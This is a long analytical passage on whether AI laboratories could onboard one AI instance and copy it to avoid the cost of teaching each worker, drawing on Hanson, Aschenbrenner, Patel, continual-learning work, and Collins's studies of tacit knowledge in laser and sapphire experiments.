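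Hanson (2016) argues in *The Age of Em* that employers of brain emulations, which he calls "ems", would want their trainees to vary a lot and their workers to vary very little. This makes sense if training comes before copying, because an employer could train 20 candidates and make a million copies of the best, even if the other 19 were disappointing. An AI laboratory could likewise onboard several instances separately and copy whichever had best learned how the laboratory works, which no employer can do with people.

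Hanson also expected short-lived copies, which he called spurs, to do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur ends or retires when the work is done. Spurs cost a half or a third as much as ems that also need rest, but they give up the chance to learn from their tasks. People already use AI instances in much the same way, starting each one from a saved state and discarding it afterwards. If Hanson is right about the economics, it can make sense to onboard one worker thoroughly and then copy it, even though the copies learn nothing lasting.

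Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extended the argument from emulated brains to AI in general. He observed that a person needs two or three decades to grow up and be educated before doing productive work, and that raising a child in the United States cost more than $200,000, whereas anyone with the hardware could copy a digital mind very quickly. This comparison is about general training, so it is weak evidence about onboarding.

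Sotala distinguished copying a whole mind from copying a single skill. Copying a whole mind requires only enough hardware. Moving one skill to another mind requires separating it from everything else the first mind knows, and Sotala acknowledged that this depends on how easy digital minds turn out to be to understand and modify. A laboratory with one well-onboarded instance can therefore run as many copies of it as its computers allow, but it would have more difficulty transferring what that instance knows to a newer model or combining what two instances learned separately.

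An em learns as a person does, so its brain contains everything it has learned at work, and any copy has it too. A language model's weights don't change as an instance works, so to give a copy that instance's experience, someone must either pass on its context and files or retrain the model. Hanson could assume that copying a worker copies its experience, but anyone who applies his argument to AI models has to show that it does.

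### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner relies on the argument more than most because he expects such a large surge. In June 2024 he estimated that the chips available in 2027 could do the thinking of 100 million human researchers, even with half the chips reserved for experiments. By his count, a leading AI laboratory had a few hundred researchers when he wrote.

Onboarding 100 million human researchers would be impractical. Suppose a laboratory starts with 400 researchers, each of whom teaches four newcomers at a time, and training takes six months. If everyone who finishes training becomes a teacher, the staff grows fivefold every six months and reaches 100 million after eight rounds, or four years. During those four years, only half-trained people would be doing any research. Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in about one year,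 which would be impossible if onboarding them took four years.

He gives several reasons to think that even the first instance would learn quickly. It could read every machine-learning paper, think hard about every experiment the laboratory had ever run and keep all of the laboratory's code in its context. Human newcomers would ideally do the same, but none has the time. This would give the instance much of the laboratory's explicit local knowledge, though not whatever was left out of the records of old experiments.

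The strongest evidence that Aschenbrenner takes local knowledge seriously is his reply to an objection from his friend James Bradbury. Bradbury asked why, if more research effort speeds up AI so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning don't contribute more to progress at the leading companies. His own answer was that they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replied that they also lack the companies' accumulated knowledge of how to train the largest models. In his view, they don't know which problems matter, and they compare their ideas with badly tuned versions of existing methods, so nobody can tell whether the ideas are improvements.

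On this view, thousands of able researchers are of little use to the leading companies because nobody has onboarded them. A newly trained AI model would be in a similar position, with general skill but no knowledge of the company's own work, although it could work faster and read more. Aschenbrenner's reply therefore makes onboarding the first instance more important, because otherwise every copy would lack that knowledge too.

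The January 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, which Patel developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, goes further in two ways. First, a company could copy whole teams. If a small group has worked unusually well together, the company could run a thousand copies of it on a thousand projects. Hanson had the same idea in 1994 and called the results "team families". Copying teams is a good answer to the problem of collective tacit knowledge. Princeton lost Wilson's physicists when they moved to Los Alamos, but a copied team could be in both places. The copies would still have to learn about anything outside the team, such as a new laboratory's equipment or the people who run it.

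Patel also imagines merging, in which a central AI makes specialised copies of itself and later absorbs what they have learned through written summaries, exchanges of internal representations or direct changes to its weights. His example is an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that learns from every customer conversation and engineering decision its copies have handled. Merging would deal with the drift between copies, which copying alone does not.

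Summaries already exist, but they lose information. Exchanging internal representations without misunderstanding, or editing an insight into a model's weights, is much more speculative. Patel treats both as capabilities of future systems, and a few months later complained about how much current models forget.

Copying also makes more onboarding worthwhile, because many copies can share the benefit of the same training. A company will not spend ten years teaching every system it owns to an engineer who may leave in three, but it might if thousands of copies would gain that knowledge. Copies might then start work knowing far more about the company than any human employee ever has, and comparing them with a human newcomer's ramp-up time would understate the advantage of copying.

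### What the argument assumes

Copying reduces *N*(*T* + *c*) to *T* + *Nc* only if a laboratory can fully onboard one instance, it can save and copy what that instance has learned, and all the copies need the same knowledge.

Onboarding one instance is more plausible if it can acquire a laboratory's local knowledge mostly by reading and asking questions. It is less plausible if the instance has to develop judgement over months of work, as a human researcher does, because what it learns may not fit in its context. If the instance never becomes more than half as useful as an expert, the laboratory can still make 1,000 copies, but each will have the same limitation. Sceptics mainly dispute whether the models can learn a laboratory's work well enough.

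An instance is easy to save if everything it knows is in its weights and context, since both are data. Saving is harder if some of the knowledge is elsewhere. For example, an instance may do well partly because a particular engineer answers its messages within minutes, and a thousand copies cannot all expect that. Similarly, a copy of Hanson's lawyer would have her skill but not her job.

The last assumption, that all copies need the same knowledge, would be close to true for a company that wants 40,000 customer-service agents. Research is more varied. Los Alamos needed people who understood explosives, people who understood neutrons and people who could find a machinist. A laboratory with eight such specialities might have to onboard eight instances, which would take 8*T*. If it then runs 1,000 copies, that is still less than 1% of the 1,000*T* needed to teach each one separately. The saving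 becomes doubtful only if nearly every copy needs to know something different. Hanson also worried that a large family of copies thinks too much alike for work that depends on creativity.

### Interviews about a company of copies

If copying removed onboarding entirely, something else would determine how fast research went. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who considered almost exactly this case. They imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each with that employee's abilities and thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The company had enough chips to run the copies, plus its usual supply for experiments.

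A copy of an existing employee presumably knows where everything is and which results to trust, so the scenario assumes that no onboarding is needed. The interviewers did not ask how long an AI would take to learn the company. The answers are useful as evidence about the remaining limits.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Time needed for a given amount of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
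| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' progress in 2 years; 10 years' in 4 or 5; 30 years' in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' progress in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in about 4 months; 10 years' in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1 year; 10 years' in 1 or 2 |

Forethought summarizes the overall estimates as a pace 2 to 20 times faster, a small gain from 900 times as much thinking. Most of the researchers said this was because experiments take time and need computing power that the copies could not create by thinking. One said their company already had experiments waiting for chips. Aschenbrenner also considers this the most important limit, and expects roughly a tenfold acceleration from a millionfold increase in research effort.

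These opinions date from March 2024, when AI tools mostly helped programmers with short pieces of code. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional contacts and thought them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. The five stressed how uncertain they were, and their estimates differ by a factor of ten. They agreed much more about what would slow the company than about how fast it would progress.

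One of them also raised a version of Brooks's law that applies even to fully onboarded copies. Copies might struggle to divide up the work, or spend their time reviewing each other's code, so that development "actually slows down the more engineers you add". Brooks blamed late projects on communication as well as training. Twenty people form 190 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and 60 people form 1,770. Copying an onboarded instance avoids the training, but each copy still adds pairs. But another researcher thought that AI workers with the same weights might coordinate better than people do, without executives who become bottlenecks for information or departments that pursue their own interests.

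Even if computing power is the main limit, onboarding matters because a badly informed instance can easily waste an experiment. Los Alamos could tolerate some slow learners while it waited for uranium, since a physicist who was still learning did not use any up. Aschenbrenner tells of an intern at a leading laboratory who kept suggesting experiments that a senior researcher said were unnecessary because he could already predict the results. The senior researcher's experience saved the company computing time. A company that made a thousand copies of him instead of the intern would avoid filling its queue with such experiments.

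The five researchers disagreed about how much such judgement is worth. Two thought better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by only 10% to 15%, while two others thought they would at least double its speed. One argued that many people already choose experiments well, that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do, and that past experiments are a poor guide to future ones. If so, a newcomer who has not studied the laboratory's history has missed less than Aschenbrenner supposes, and copying the supervisor would help less too.

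## The case that copies still have to learn the laboratory

A laboratory can copy an onboarded instance only if it has one. In his January 2025 essay, Patel imagined companies copying whole teams of AI workers, but in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast he argued that the models then available could not learn a job the way employees do. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A model may start out better than an average person, but it is no better at the job after six months.

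Patel had spent probably more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast. He wanted them to tidy transcripts, pick clips worth posting and help write essays, all short tasks done entirely in text, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors became very good by noticing what he and his audience liked, and he didn't have to design any exercises for them. He still paid a person to rewrite transcripts, though a model could technically do it, because the person would learn his preferences.

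Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one attempt each. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes become, nobody learns to play, because nobody gets to blow, listen and adjust. When the session ended, the model likewise lost whatever it had picked up from the paragraphs he rewrote.

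If he is right, a laboratory that spends *T*, the cost of teaching one newcomer, gets only a set of notes. If it then runs 1,000 copies, all of them will still be beginners after reading the notes.

The saxophone example makes the problem look worse than it is for some kinds of knowledge. Playing the saxophone is a somatic skill in Collins's sense, which no human could learn from instructions either. But a one-line note is enough to warn a newcomer that a dataset contains mislabelled entries. Patel's editors are a better comparison for research because they learned judgement, and it is hard to see what note he could have written to teach them that.

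### Five minutes after arriving

Aschenbrenner, who expects a surge of 100 million automated researchers, described much the same weakness a year before Patel did. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he listed an "onboarding problem" among the things AI companies still had to solve. He compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or old messages, talked to the team or spent time with the code. Such an employee isn't much use yet, but will be in a month. He thought a very long context might make a model similarly useful.

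His own conversion rate gives a rough estimate of the context length needed. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one), or 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week. At that rate, a context window of a million tokens would hold about four weeks of a person's thinking, and six months would take more than six million. These figures leave out everything the person reads.

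In a later essay, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers a six-month period because people often say that employees take that long to become a net benefit. He grants that context windows might grow large enough to hold six months of experience, but doubts that this would solve the problem. Models tend to do worse as their contexts fill up, and a store that only grows cannot keep absorbing lessons from more and more users. People compress what they learn, which also helps them generalise. He concludes that lessons will have to go back into the weights.

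His point about ever more users applies less to a research surge, because the copies need to know only one laboratory, not every office in the economy, and that much information might fit. The decline in performance is a more serious problem, because an instance that has read everything but can no longer use it well is not fully onboarded.

### Replies to Patel

Mowshowitz doubts that the students are as badly off as Patel suggests. They could have millions of tokens of notes, look up far more when they need it, and write software for the parts they can't do themselves. The teacher can also send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as necessary. If a second instance does better over many trials, the improvement must therefore come from the notes, whereas a second child who plays better than the first may simply be more musical. To stop Claude Code from undoing the optimisation,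 Mowshowitz suggests explaining the reason for it in a comment beside the code, as a programmer would for a colleague, though he did not yet know whether this worked. He adds that companies routinely spend years training people before their work is worth their salary, and few have put comparable effort into an AI.

Repeating an attempt is easy when the task is to write a paragraph, but much harder when each attempt takes three months and uses up a share of the laboratory's chips. In a later essay, Patel calls a task "grindable" if developers can run many attempts at it in parallel, in a simulator that resets exactly. Most coding exercises are grindable, while winning a court case or building a business is not. AI research includes both kinds of task. An instance can practise fixing a broken training script a thousand times in an afternoon, but nobody can replay last year to see whether different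 projects would have been better.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Patel that learning on the job is very useful, but does not accept that people have a special way of doing it that models lack. They disagree about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and the training software adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Patel considers this too clumsy, because somebody has to build a practice environment for every small part of a job. Greenblatt guesses that people learn in a similar way, by noticing that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and changing what they do. He thinks current models judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially once training rewards them for a favourable verdict, and learn less from each example. He regards both as differences of degree, and models were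 improving at both.

Even a difference of degree can be very large, and Patel later estimated that models learn from examples during training about a millionth as efficiently as humans. This hardly matters in a subject with millions of examples, but a laboratory may have abandoned only 20 projects, and a newcomer has to learn from those. Greenblatt replies that AI companies will compensate in other ways, such as generating practice tasks, using more computing power where feedback is scarce, and sharing what a model learns in one training run across many copies. He expects AI research to be fully automated before models match the best people at learning on the job, which would mean that the first AI research surges use copies that learn more slowly than those people.

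Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagrees with Patel mainly about dates. Patel gives even odds that by 2032 an AI will be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person, while Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance by the end of 2028. He reasons that once AI systems program better than any human, research on algorithms will speed up, and an invention that would otherwise have come in 2032 will arrive within the year. His answer therefore relies on a research surge to solve the onboarding problem. Badly onboarded copies might still do enough general research to invent a better way of learning, but they would have to work without it during the early part of the surge.

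### Continual learning by late 2026

Some AI developers expected a quicker solution. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel.

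Adjusting the weights as the model works, which is the obvious method, tends to destroy what the model already knows. The same weights hold many pieces of knowledge, so changing them to store a new one damages others, often suddenly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer, the human brain avoids it because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly.

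In May 2026 Anthropic released a trial version of "dreaming", a feature that does not change the model's weights. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes it as a background job. A model reads the agents' existing memory files and up to 100 of their past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and methods that worked, removes duplicate and outdated entries, and writes a new set of files. The old set remains, so a developer can go back to it. In Patel's analogy, dreaming gives every student better notes, but it does not make the students more experienced.

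Early reports are encouraging but limited. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, reported that dreaming had raised its task completion rate sixfold, according to HotNews.ro's *Anthropic introduce „visarea”, un sistem care permite agenților AI să învețe*. Since a completion rate cannot exceed 100%, the agents must have been completing fewer than 17% of those tasks before. In an Anthropic demonstration, agents had to land mining drones on the Moon from a fictional spacecraft. They tried six sites in simulation with mixed success. Overnight, a dreaming agent reviewed the attempts and wrote a landing manual, and the next day's simulated landings went much better. This is a good example of quick learning on a task that agents can practice repeatedly.

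Dreaming is also difficult because, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) points out, an agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what it will do next. Human colleagues have the same difficulty when they write a handover document, but a newcomer can usually ask them about whatever they left out.

Work on the weights themselves was at an earlier stage. Google Research built a prototype called Hope, in which some parts change quickly to handle the immediate context, others change more slowly, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. Hope did better than several standard designs on tests of language and finding facts in long texts. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer interviewed for IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, said these results do not solve forgetting. He also warned that a model that never stops learning may behave differently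 for different users, which makes it harder to trust and secure.

In November 2026 researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities announced that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model received its own weights, software for testing its changes, and graded answers to practice problems in mathematics. Its best edit raised its accuracy on problems it had not seen from 57.2% to 63.8%. It withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Nobody had yet replicated the work. The practice problems came from a pool of 3,000, and even if the result holds up, few laboratories could supply that many graded examples of their own conventions.

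Dreaming relies on past sessions, so it cannot help the first instances on their first day. But if a newcomer needs 100 working days of experience, 100 instances can accumulate that much in a day, and one night's dreaming could cover all of it. They would still learn less than 100 days' worth, because most of them would make the same first-day mistakes, and they could not discover the second-day mistakes until they had stopped making those. If the lessons come in ten such layers, each learned only after the one before, the ramp-up takes about ten days, or longer if some lessons depend on experiments that run for weeks. Pooling experience could thus shorten the ramp-up a good deal, though this is a calculation and no one has yet measured the effect in a laboratory.

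### Who supplies the knowledge

A more moderate argument is that copies can learn a laboratory, but someone has to collect what they need to know. In *Knowledge Activation*, a preprint based on work at Yahoo, Bakal (2026) contends that collecting this knowledge has become the main obstacle to using software agents in companies, ahead of limits in the models' ability. He calls the gap between a model's general knowledge and how a particular organisation does things the "Institutional Impedance Mismatch". More training on public data cannot close this gap because the missing information is private.

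Because of this mismatch, an agent that starts a task using the conventions it learned in training breaks one of the company's rules. An engineer corrects it, and it tries again and breaks another. Each failed attempt and correction stays in the agent's context, taking up room and making its reasoning worse, so the agent is less able to do the task by the time it knows the rules. The corrections also take up the time of senior engineers, who are often the only people able to make them. Bakal calls this the institutional knowledge tax. It is the same teaching load as in the made-up laboratory of 200, except that these newcomers forget what they were taught and the engineers have to teach it again.

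This also helps explain why agents can do well on public tests and then disappoint an employer. The tests mostly use open-source software, whose conventions are in the code, the contributors' guides and the text the model trained on.

Bakal's remedy is to divide a company's knowledge into small units called skills. Each covers one kind of task and sets out what to do, which tools to use, which rules apply and what to do next. It may also include a short program that checks the result. Yahoo wrote 87 of them. In an anonymous survey, 67 of its engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week, about 6% of their working time. These were impressions, and the framework's designer used the survey to argue for it. The survey is reasonable evidence that the engineers found the skills helpful, but it does not show how long an agent took to become useful with or without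 them.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes what it takes to supply such knowledge from the first day of a project. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI built a software product in which agents running on Codex, the company's programming tool, wrote every line. The team started with an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later it held about a million lines, and Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

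Lopopolo attributes the slow early progress to the agents' surroundings, not their ability. They lacked tools and a clear structure to work in, and they could see only what was in the repository. If the engineers had settled a design question in a chat thread, or all knew the answer already, the agents couldn't find it out. He compares this to an employee joining three months after the discussion. The engineers therefore moved more and more of what they knew into the repository, including plans, records of decisions, product principles and even the team's taste in emoji.

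The team first tried one large instruction file, which did not work. It took up context the agents needed for the task and made everything seem equally important. It also went out of date almost at once, and the agents could not tell which rules still applied. The team replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points agents to other documents for more information. Automatic checks make sure the documents are complete and linked to each other, and an agent regularly searches for passages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

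The result shows that a team can give its agents enough local knowledge to work productively if it organises everything around doing so. Lopopolo cautions against assuming that other teams would get the same results without a similar investment. His team also had an easier job than an established laboratory would, because it started with no old code or departed colleagues and its engineers could write down each decision as they made it. A laboratory with a ten-year history would first have to find out what its past decisions were.

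### The cost of keeping copies informed

Lopopolo's team had one product to document. The model in the previous section allowed for a laboratory with several specialities, but included onboarding only as a one-time task. Suppose a laboratory has 50 projects, and an expert needs 100 hours to collect and explain what a copy needs to know about each, or 5,000 hours in total. If a tenth of the knowledge changes every month, keeping it up to date takes another 500 hours a month.

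Twenty experts who work 160 hours a month have 3,200 hours between them. Preparing for the surge would take all of their time for about 1.6 months, and the upkeep would then take about 16% of it for as long as the surge lasted. (They need not finish everything before starting. Each expert could complete one guide in two and a half weeks, and the copies on those 20 projects could begin work.)

In general, if each of *P* projects needs *h* expert hours to set up, and a share *d* of the knowledge changes each month, experts spend *Ph* hours on setup and *dPh* hours a month on maintenance. Neither figure depends on the number of copies, so the experts would do the same amount of work whether the laboratory ran ten copies on each project or ten thousand.

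This still takes far less expert time than onboarding people. If 1,000 new employees each needed half an expert's time for six months, as in one of the earlier examples, they would use 480,000 expert hours, which would take the 20 experts twelve and a half years to provide. So if the moderate argument is right, copying keeps most of its advantage, but with a delay of some weeks and a permanent overhead that rises with the variety and pace of the work.

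This upkeep could become a problem if the surge succeeds. Suppose the copies make research go ten times faster, and the laboratory's code, results and priorities also change ten times faster. Upkeep would then take 5,000 hours of the experts' time a month, but they have only 3,200. Starting more projects would also add upkeep. Even at the original rate of change, upkeep for 320 projects would take all the experts' time.

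The result changes again if agents collect the knowledge themselves. They can read code, logs and old messages, draft the guides, and interview the experts about whatever is missing. Suppose this cuts the time an expert must spend on each project from 100 hours to 10, used for answering questions and checking drafts.

| Case | Expert hours to set up | Setup, if experts do nothing else | Upkeep as a share of experts' time |
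|---|---|---|---|
| 50 projects, experts do the work | 5,000 | 1.6 months | 16% |
| 50 projects, agents do most of it | 500 | 3 working days | 1.6% |
| 50 projects changing ten times as fast, experts do the work | 5,000 | 1.6 months | 156% |
| 50 projects changing ten times as fast, agents do most of it | 500 | 3 working days | 16% |
| 200 projects, experts do the work | 20,000 | 6.3 months | 63% |

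With agents doing most of the work, the delay nearly disappears for a laboratory that changes slowly and remains manageable for one that changes fast. This depends heavily on whether the 10 hours is realistic. It might be enough for a project whose history is in its files, but it would be far too low if the important facts are known only to people who don't realise those facts matter, because an agent can't ask about something it has no reason to suspect.

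The figures above are invented, but Lopopolo's team reported a real one. Its engineers used to spend every Friday, 20% of their week, cleaning up poor code that agents had written. They then wrote their standards down as rules and set agents to look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can check in less than a minute. The 20% is close to the model's 16% only by coincidence, since cleaning up code is not the same as updating guides. But the change suggests that agents can take over much of the upkeep once people have decided on the standards.

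### When every copy has the same mistake

Copies that share knowledge also share any errors in it. Suppose each of 1,000 human newcomers has a 1% chance of learning some convention wrongly. About ten will get it wrong, and the other 990 may notice. Now suppose 1,000 copies read one guide, which has a 1% chance of stating the convention wrongly. The average number of misinformed workers is still ten, but in practice either none of the copies will be misinformed or all of them will, with no colleague left to notice the mistake.

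Such an error can be very hard to see in research. If a guide tells the copies to compare new methods with a standard result that the laboratory has since found to be faulty, every copy on the project will misjudge its experiments in the same direction. Comparing the copies' results would normally expose a mistake, but here it makes everyone more confident. The error may well begin as a true statement that goes out of date. In the 50-project laboratory, if the experts revise the guides once a month, an average of about 5% of what the copies read will be out of date.

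Mistakes can also reinforce themselves. Lopopolo found that agents imitate whatever patterns they find in the repository, including bad ones. A copy that follows a wrong convention adds another example for later copies to imitate. Dreaming could have the same effect if agents draw a wrong lesson from their sessions and write it into their shared memory.

Once someone finds a mistake, it is much easier to correct in copies than in people. The laboratory changes one file, and every copy that starts afterwards has the correction, whereas a false belief may persist among 1,000 employees even after several memos. But the experiments that the copies ran before the correction may be worthless, so the harm depends mostly on how long the error goes unnoticed. Lopopolo's team regularly runs automatic checks to catch bad patterns within a day.

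Automatic checks work only for rules that somebody has stated precisely. For other rules, a laboratory could onboard a few instances separately, without the shared guide, and investigate any cases where they disagree with the other instances. Those few would get less done because they would have to learn the laboratory for themselves.

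## Whether a laboratory's unwritten knowledge can be written down

A guide to a laboratory contains only what its writer knew and thought worth recording. Sociologists have studied how much this leaves out by following physicists who tried to repeat an experiment that had worked elsewhere. These physicists were fully trained and had the published papers, so their position was much like that of an AI instance that has read everything on a subject but never worked in the laboratory.

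### Copying a laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. At high pressure, the electric discharge that energises the gas tends to collapse into a spark instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending pulses too short for a spark to form across the laser instead of along it. It announced its transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser, in early 1970, about two years after first running one.

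By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at all seven and then at the North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. The case suited his purpose because anyone could tell whether a laboratory had succeeded. The laser was also small and cheap, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

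Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried with preprints and internal reports as well as published articles. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had the technique, through visits, telephone calls or the transfer of staff. Four of the twelve links he charted involved somebody moving between laboratories for a long period. Even after a visit, an attempt often failed, and more visits and calls followed. In his later book *Changing Order*, Collins added that nobody succeeded by learning from a middleman who had not built the laser himself.

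Some gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove you had done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. British universities saw each other as competitors. Hosts let visitors look around and answered their questions but volunteered nothing, and one said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

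Other gaps existed because the builders did not know what made their own lasers work. The Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives the example of a large capacitor. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire from there to the top electrode was too long, so the laser would not fire. People who had visited a working laboratory knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

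A builder could also pass on too much. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to machine the electrodes this way found it impossible. But another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. Collins reckoned that a conversation between the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

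Seven laboratories are a small sample, and a physicist who can telephone an expert has little reason to persist with reading alone. Collins allowed that somebody might reinvent the laser without help. He also noted that a later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned the article's authors, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

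All this contact took up the time of the people who already had the knowledge. The most advanced British laboratory became harder to approach as enquiries mounted. One of the laser's inventors said that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development programme for a year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles. An AI that knew what he knew and could answer the same questions would have saved him most of that year.

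### Five obstacles in one measurement

A quarter of a century later, Collins studied a technique that had taken much longer to spread. The quality factor, *Q*, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, its amplitude after *t* seconds is e^(−π*ft*/*Q*) times its starting value. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University had been reporting values of *Q* up to 400 million for sapphire. At 40,000 vibrations a second, a crystal with a *Q* of 400 million takes about 37 minutes to lose half its amplitude. Groups elsewhere wanted to use sapphire in gravitational-wave detectors, but they could measure no more than about 50 million, which corresponds to less than five minutes. Some began to doubt the Russian figures.

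To measure *Q*, an experimenter hangs the crystal from a thread in a vacuum, sets it ringing and times the decay. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, and every leak makes the result too low. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) followed a Glasgow group as it learned from a Moscow physicist, whom he calls Checkhov, how to prevent these losses. He lists five kinds of knowledge that may pass between laboratories only through personal contact.

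*Concealed knowledge* is what people keep back on purpose or leave out because a journal has no room for it. *Mismatched salience* occurs when many things might affect the result and the two groups pay attention to different ones, so the expert does not think to mention something that the learner does not think to ask about. The Glasgow group pumped air out of its chamber for two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov pumped for about half as long, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for trial runs, which let him try more arrangements. He also hung his crystals on very short threads. A diagram in the Moscow group's book showed a short thread, but a reader could easily have assumed it was not to scale.

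*Ostensive knowledge* has to be shown, because words and pictures do not convey it. The Moscow book had said that the clamp mattered, but the Glasgow physicists understood how much care it needed only when they watched Checkhov adjust it repeatedly. *Unrecognized knowledge* is a habit that nobody knows affects the result, and a visitor may pick it up, also without knowing it. *Uncognized knowledge* is what people use when they speak their own language grammatically without being able to say how. Collins thought it played no part here, since physicists in Glasgow and Moscow already shared a way of doing science.

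The Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but they got no high reading in either place. He left them a piece of sapphire that he believed was very good. Over three weeks they tried 20 ways of hanging it and never measured more than about 20 million. When they wrote to him about it, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. In June 1999, during another week-long visit, they measured more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

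Personal contact was not strictly necessary, because an Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had reproduced the result independently. The Glasgow physicists lost three weeks because they lacked a fact that somebody in Moscow had written in a notebook. Anyone with access to the notebooks could have looked it up in a few minutes.

The researchers thought patience was the main thing they had learned from Checkhov. Before he came, they tended to accept a value if several runs in a morning gave the same one. Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed it. Collins therefore proposed that papers should report how difficult an experiment was. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and a new sample now takes around seven runs, so a reader would know not to give up after 20.

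### Whether weapons designers' judgement could disappear

MacKenzie and Spinardi based their claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented partly on interviews with designers at Los Alamos and at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. Both laboratories had enormous computer programs for predicting how a weapon would behave, but the designers were emphatic that the programs did not replace human judgement. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, reported that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers and that the number was falling quickly as people retired. The designers had an obvious interest in being thought irreplaceable, but they were also best placed to know where the programs fell short.

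The two sociologists also compared national programmes. The Soviet Union tried to copy the American plutonium bomb using a detailed description from a spy at Los Alamos, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original. Britain, several of whose scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, also tried to copy it, but took longer than the Americans and ended up with a noticeably different design.

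These dates are weak evidence about tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country ruined by war, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. The supply of materials also limited the speed of much of the American project. Britain is a more informative case because it had people with first-hand experience as well as documents. But Los Alamos had employed several thousand people, and the few scientists who returned to Britain could bring back only the parts of the work they had done themselves.

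The two sociologists' claim is still influential. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke complicate the claim in *Repairing Credibility* (2012), which describes how the weapons laboratories responded when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. New designers could no longer develop their judgement by checking their predictions against nuclear tests. The laboratories came to rely much more on computer simulation and on experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. They tried to find another way of knowing whether the weapons would work, rather than preserving the old skill intact.

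An AI laboratory could do the same. If its senior researchers choose experiments by a feel for the subject that they can't explain, its AI instances may be able to choose equally well without that feel by running many small trials. This would take computing power instead of teaching time, and it would help only where small trials reliably predict the results of large ones.

### When writing things down is worth the trouble

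Sociologists tend to ask whether people could write their knowledge down, but the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray asked in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) whether they had any reason to. They argued that much of what scholars call tacit is knowledge that people left unwritten because recording it wasn't worthwhile. They also pointed out that a group may have written its knowledge down long ago and then learned it so thoroughly that nobody consults the document any more, which can lead an observer to conclude that no document exists.

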